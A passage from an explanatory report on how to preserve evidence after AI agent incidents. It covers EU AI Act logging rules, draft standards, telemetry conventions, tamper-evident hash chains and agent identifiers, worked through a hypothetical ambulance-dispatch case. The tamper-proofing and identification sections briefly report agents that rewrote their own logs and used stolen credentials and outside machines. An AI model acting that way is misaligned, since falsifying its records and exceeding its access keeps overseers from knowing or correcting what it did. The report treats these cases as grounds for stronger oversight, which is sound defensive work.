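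For a fast answer, though, the stored inputs and outside data seem more important than the original random numbers. Investigators can compare repeated runs without those numbers, but more runs won't recover a protocol that the library overwrote on Saturday, and that record can't be added later either.

The word probabilities are the obvious item to drop. Suppose a model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens and the software stores each probability in two bytes. The probabilities then take 200 kilobytes per output token, or 100 megabytes for a 500-token answer, while the answer's text takes about two kilobytes. A summary of the probabilities would take much less space. Mahale accepts that dropping them doesn't rule out attribution but makes estimates of indirect effects less precise.

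The list has one large gap. Its types of step cover only what machines do, so the record has no place for the dispatcher's click. A proposal called SAFE, which TinyFish says more than 120 organisations back, is better on this point because its nine kinds of evidence to preserve after an agent incident include any human approvals and the agent's permissions. A record of permissions would also have helped in the dispute over Amazon's coding tool, where the two sides argued about how much access the tool should have had.

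Sidhu and colleagues would also record the organisation's own decisions, such as changes to safeguards and how staff approve them. If a supervisor switched off a warning the week before the fatal call, that decision may appear only in an email.

### What the EU will require

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their life. The 2026 amendment postponed this duty to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and ranking emergency calls. Lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of standards and national authorities.

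The Act requires enough detail to spot risks and major changes, and to let the provider and the deployer monitor the system. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, lists these as the start and end of each session, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. No equivalent list covers the dispatch agent, so its provider might comply by logging that the agent proposed "low" at 23:14, without the transcript or the protocol. A regulator will be able to demand the logs, but the provider will already have decided how much they contain.

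Logs may also be deleted too soon. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, while providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. If the fatal call comes in spring 2029, the companies would have set aside its trace, but by the end of the year they could lawfully delete most of that week's other logs, including the ordinary calls investigators need for comparison. The documentation would survive, but it describes how the agent was meant to work, not what it did on a given night.

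The postponement also means that some duties apply before the Act requires the records that would support them. Since August 2, 2026, people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems have had a right to an explanation from the deployer. Mahale reads the duty to investigate serious incidents as having applied since the same day. If that is right, companies have a duty to investigate incidents 16 months before the Act requires them to keep the logs they would need.

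### Two standards still in draft

A technical standard could fill in what the Act leaves open. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its official journal, a company that follows the standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. However, the Commission's request for a logging standard does not help settle what the standard should contain. Mahale counts 32 words of specification in the request, which require the standard to cover everything in Article 12.

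The result so far is CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), draft prEN 18229-1 from the European standards bodies. It has clauses on retention, on protecting logs and on events that help a deployer monitor a system. The contents list of the German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), also includes a table of "traceability levels". Mahale writes that drafts at this stage are not public, but DIN sells this one from €90.50, so a provider can read it before designing its logs and check whether it goes as far as Mahale's level 2.

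The standard is late. Its deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026, according to slides on the website of the Council of the EU, and the draft was still open for comment until August 20. No published version seems to have appeared by early December. If national standards bodies respond favourably, CEN-CENELEC can skip the formal vote and leave their comments for the next edition, according to its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). That saves months, but a complaint that the draft requires too little detail might then affect only the second edition.

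The European draft builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which reached its final draft in spring 2026. The international standard supplies the technical content, and the European one ties it to the Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

VDE describes an earlier version, from 2025, that strongly emphasizes error details, including codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery. Those details would help little with the ambulance call, because the agent reported no error. That version also calls for logging when a person intervenes, which is more useful. It sets no fixed format, so two suppliers could both comply and still produce incompatible records.

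A common format may come sooner from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose conventions let different monitoring tools read the same telemetry. Greptime (2026) lists recent additions to its conventions for AI agents, including details of tool calls, retrieval steps and whole workflows. None of these additions covers the chips a model ran on or the random numbers it used, so the format suits reading a trace better than replaying one.

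These conventions are unfinished too. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", and Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project had made no official release from its new home for the AI conventions by August 21, 2026. A company can adopt the conventions now but should store their version with each trace, because field names can change. For example, version 1.37 renamed the field that identifies the model's provider, so a search for the new name would miss older traces.

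One setting to check on the first day is whether the monitoring software records prompts and outputs. OpenObserve, a vendor of such software, notes that standard conventions leave them out by default because they are sensitive. A company that keeps the default may get a list of steps, times and token counts, with none of the text. The trace of the fatal call would then show that a transcription took place but not that the transcript contained "test". Mahale thinks most monitoring software already reaches level 1, which seems generous if prompts and outputs are left out by default. Models also find the failing step much less often when the inputs are missing.

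### Keep a copy that the agent cannot change

A complete trace is of little use if the agent could have rewritten it, as some of OpenAI's agents did with theirs. The best protection is to record the agent's actions from outside. A separate program between the agent and its tools can copy each request and save it under an account the agent can't use, in storage that allows new entries but not changes. If the agent's log shows a different command from the one the tool received, the outside copy reveals the difference.

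This works only for actions that pass through the recording program. If an agent runs commands on its own machine, the operating system has to record them. An agent that takes control of the machine may be able to interfere with that record, so copies should leave the machine within seconds.

Hashes can show whether anyone changed the log later. Suppose the log of the fatal call has three entries. The software hashes the first entry, then the second entry together with the first hash, then the third entry together with the second hash. If someone changes "test" to "chest" in the first entry, all three recomputed hashes will differ from the originals.

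A careful forger could recompute all three hashes. To guard against this, the software company can send its latest hash to the ambulance service every minute. The forger would then have to alter the ambulance service's record as well. Someone could still delete entries written since the last hash was sent without leaving a mismatch, but those entries cover at most a minute of activity.

A hash can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the speech software transcribes "chest" as "test", the chain preserves the error, just as it would preserve a faked command. The call recording exposes the transcription error and the outside copy exposes the faked command, so investigators need these independent records as well as the hashes.

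The copies should also belong to different organisations, since a single administrator with access to both could change both. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that the holder of a model hash and sign its weights and datasets, so that others can later check that a copy is unchanged and see who vouched for it. They list custody of evidence passed between companies as an unsolved problem. In a small case like the ambulance call, a dated list of who received each file, with the file's hash, covers most of what a court would ask.

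### Identify the agent to outsiders

Everyone in the ambulance case knows whose agent it was, but after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, outsiders waited five days to learn whose agents had carried it out.

An agent identifier could shorten the time it takes to find an agent's operator. It is a label on each request the agent sends, naming the operator and the run. The operator signs the label with a secret key and publishes a matching key, so anyone who receives the request can check that the label is genuine. With these labels, Hugging Face could have looked up the operator in its own logs on the first day.

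However, a misbehaving agent may send requests without the label. The operator's network can add the label to outgoing traffic, but an agent that finds another way out will be anonymous again. OpenAI's agents used outside machines and stolen credentials, so a label might have covered only some of their traffic. A missing label also means little while most legitimate agents don't use one. Labels would probably work best for agents that stay within their operator's network and cause harm there by mistake, which may well be the larger group.

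GovAI recommends that reporting laws require more reliable attribution of agents and specify what data frontier developers must preserve. It also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which the EU's reporting rules do not require, and for follow-up to check that developers carry out their plans to fix failures. A preservation rule should cover runnable models as well as logs, because outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack couldn't run the prototype that carried out most of it. These proposals concern frontier developers, so in the ambulance case they could apply to the model's supplier but not the software company.

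The ambulance run still needs its own identifier so that investigators can match records across three organisations. Suppose the model's supplier handles 30 requests a minute from the software company's customers. If the two companies' clocks may differ by up to 40 seconds in either direction, about 40 requests could be the one involved in the death. Investigators could narrow them down by reading the text, if the supplier kept it. If each request carried a run number, they could find the right one immediately.

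### What a car's event recorder can settle

Cars offer a precedent in the event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking, accelerator and seat-belt data around a crash. The EU has required one in all new cars since July 2024. American rules specify what a recorder must store but don't require carmakers to install one.

The recorder helped investigators establish what happened in the crash in Spring, Texas, where officials first said that nobody had been driving. Fire had damaged the recorder, but investigators repaired it. In October 2021, six months after the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board reported that the data showed someone in the driver's seat, with the belt fastened, at the moment of impact. Without the recorder, the position of the bodies would have remained the main evidence.

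Event recorders are good evidence of what a car and its driver did, but not of why automated software made a choice. In the Uber crash in Tempe, an ordinary recorder could have supplied the speed and braking, but investigators needed the driving system's own records to learn that the software had detected the pedestrian without ever classifying her correctly.

A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping requires a second kind of recorder, which stores when the system switched on or off and when it asked the driver to take over. The record shows whether the automation was in control, and so whether it was involved in the crash. Even a perfect record wouldn't show whether the automation contributed, because that depends on whether a different decision by the software would have avoided the crash.

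A sudden deceleration triggers a car's recorder to save its data, but most AI agents have no comparable trigger. Nothing in the dispatch agent reacts when it ranks a dying caller "low". Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An agent that saved its trace only after an automatic alarm could therefore miss a large share of the cases that matter. It has to record every run and let people decide afterwards which records to keep.

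The precedent also suggests that the first version of a rule will require too little data. In December 2024, after years of experience with five-second recordings, the US road safety regulator adopted a rule extending the period recorded before a crash to 20 seconds.

### Privacy, secrets and divided records

Text traces need little storage. If the agent handles 1,000 calls a day and each trace takes 100 kilobytes, ten years of traces come to 365 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Agents that work through screenshots or video need far more, as would a service that kept every word's probabilities.

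That disk would also hold medical details from 3.65 million emergency calls. Mahale wants companies to keep traces for ten years, the same period as the documentation, but acknowledges not having analysed what EU data protection law says about this. Removing names may not protect callers, because a reader can often identify them from an address or an unusual illness. Sidhu and colleagues raise the same concern about data that organisations have pseudonymised or combined.

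Keeping every trace for ten years seems hard to justify here. The ambulance service could keep all traces for six months, and keep for ten years only those linked to a death, a serious injury or a complaint. It could also keep traces from a random 1% of ordinary calls, or 36,500 over the decade, so that investigators can check how often a suspicious step also appears in calls that end well. Some harms will come to light only after the service has deleted the relevant trace. If someone else kept a copy, the service can use hashes to prove that it is genuine, but it can't use them to recover a lost trace.

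The software company may regard its standing instructions as a trade secret, and the model's supplier may not want to disclose its chips or software versions. The software company can give the ambulance service a hash of the instructions now and show the text only to an investigator after an incident. If the text matches the hash, it is the text the company committed to, and storing the hash in each trace ties the instructions to a particular run. For short texts, the company should add a secret random string before hashing. Otherwise someone could hash likely values, such as "low" and "high", and see which matches.

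Nobody holds the whole record, which is the harder problem. The software company can meet most of the twelve requirements alone, but not the one for a shared key. Because it rents the model, it also depends on the model's supplier for the random numbers, the probabilities and the exact version. The AI Act's retention duties don't solve this, because they require each company to keep only the logs under its control. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that there is also no standard way for an outsider to obtain evidence from a model's provider.

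Contracts are the practical way to secure these records for now, and the ambulance service has the most leverage before it signs. It can ask for a shared run number, the model version stored with every answer, and notice before the model changes. It can also ask each supplier to name a person who will suspend deletion within an hour, at any time of day, and to require the same terms from its own suppliers. A small service may not get all of this from a large supplier, but if the supplier refuses a term, the service will know which questions it won't be able to answer after a death.

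Once a year, the service and its suppliers should pick an ordinary call at random and try to answer every question in the first table within a day. If the copy of the agent won't start, or the traces contain no words, they can fix the problem that week.
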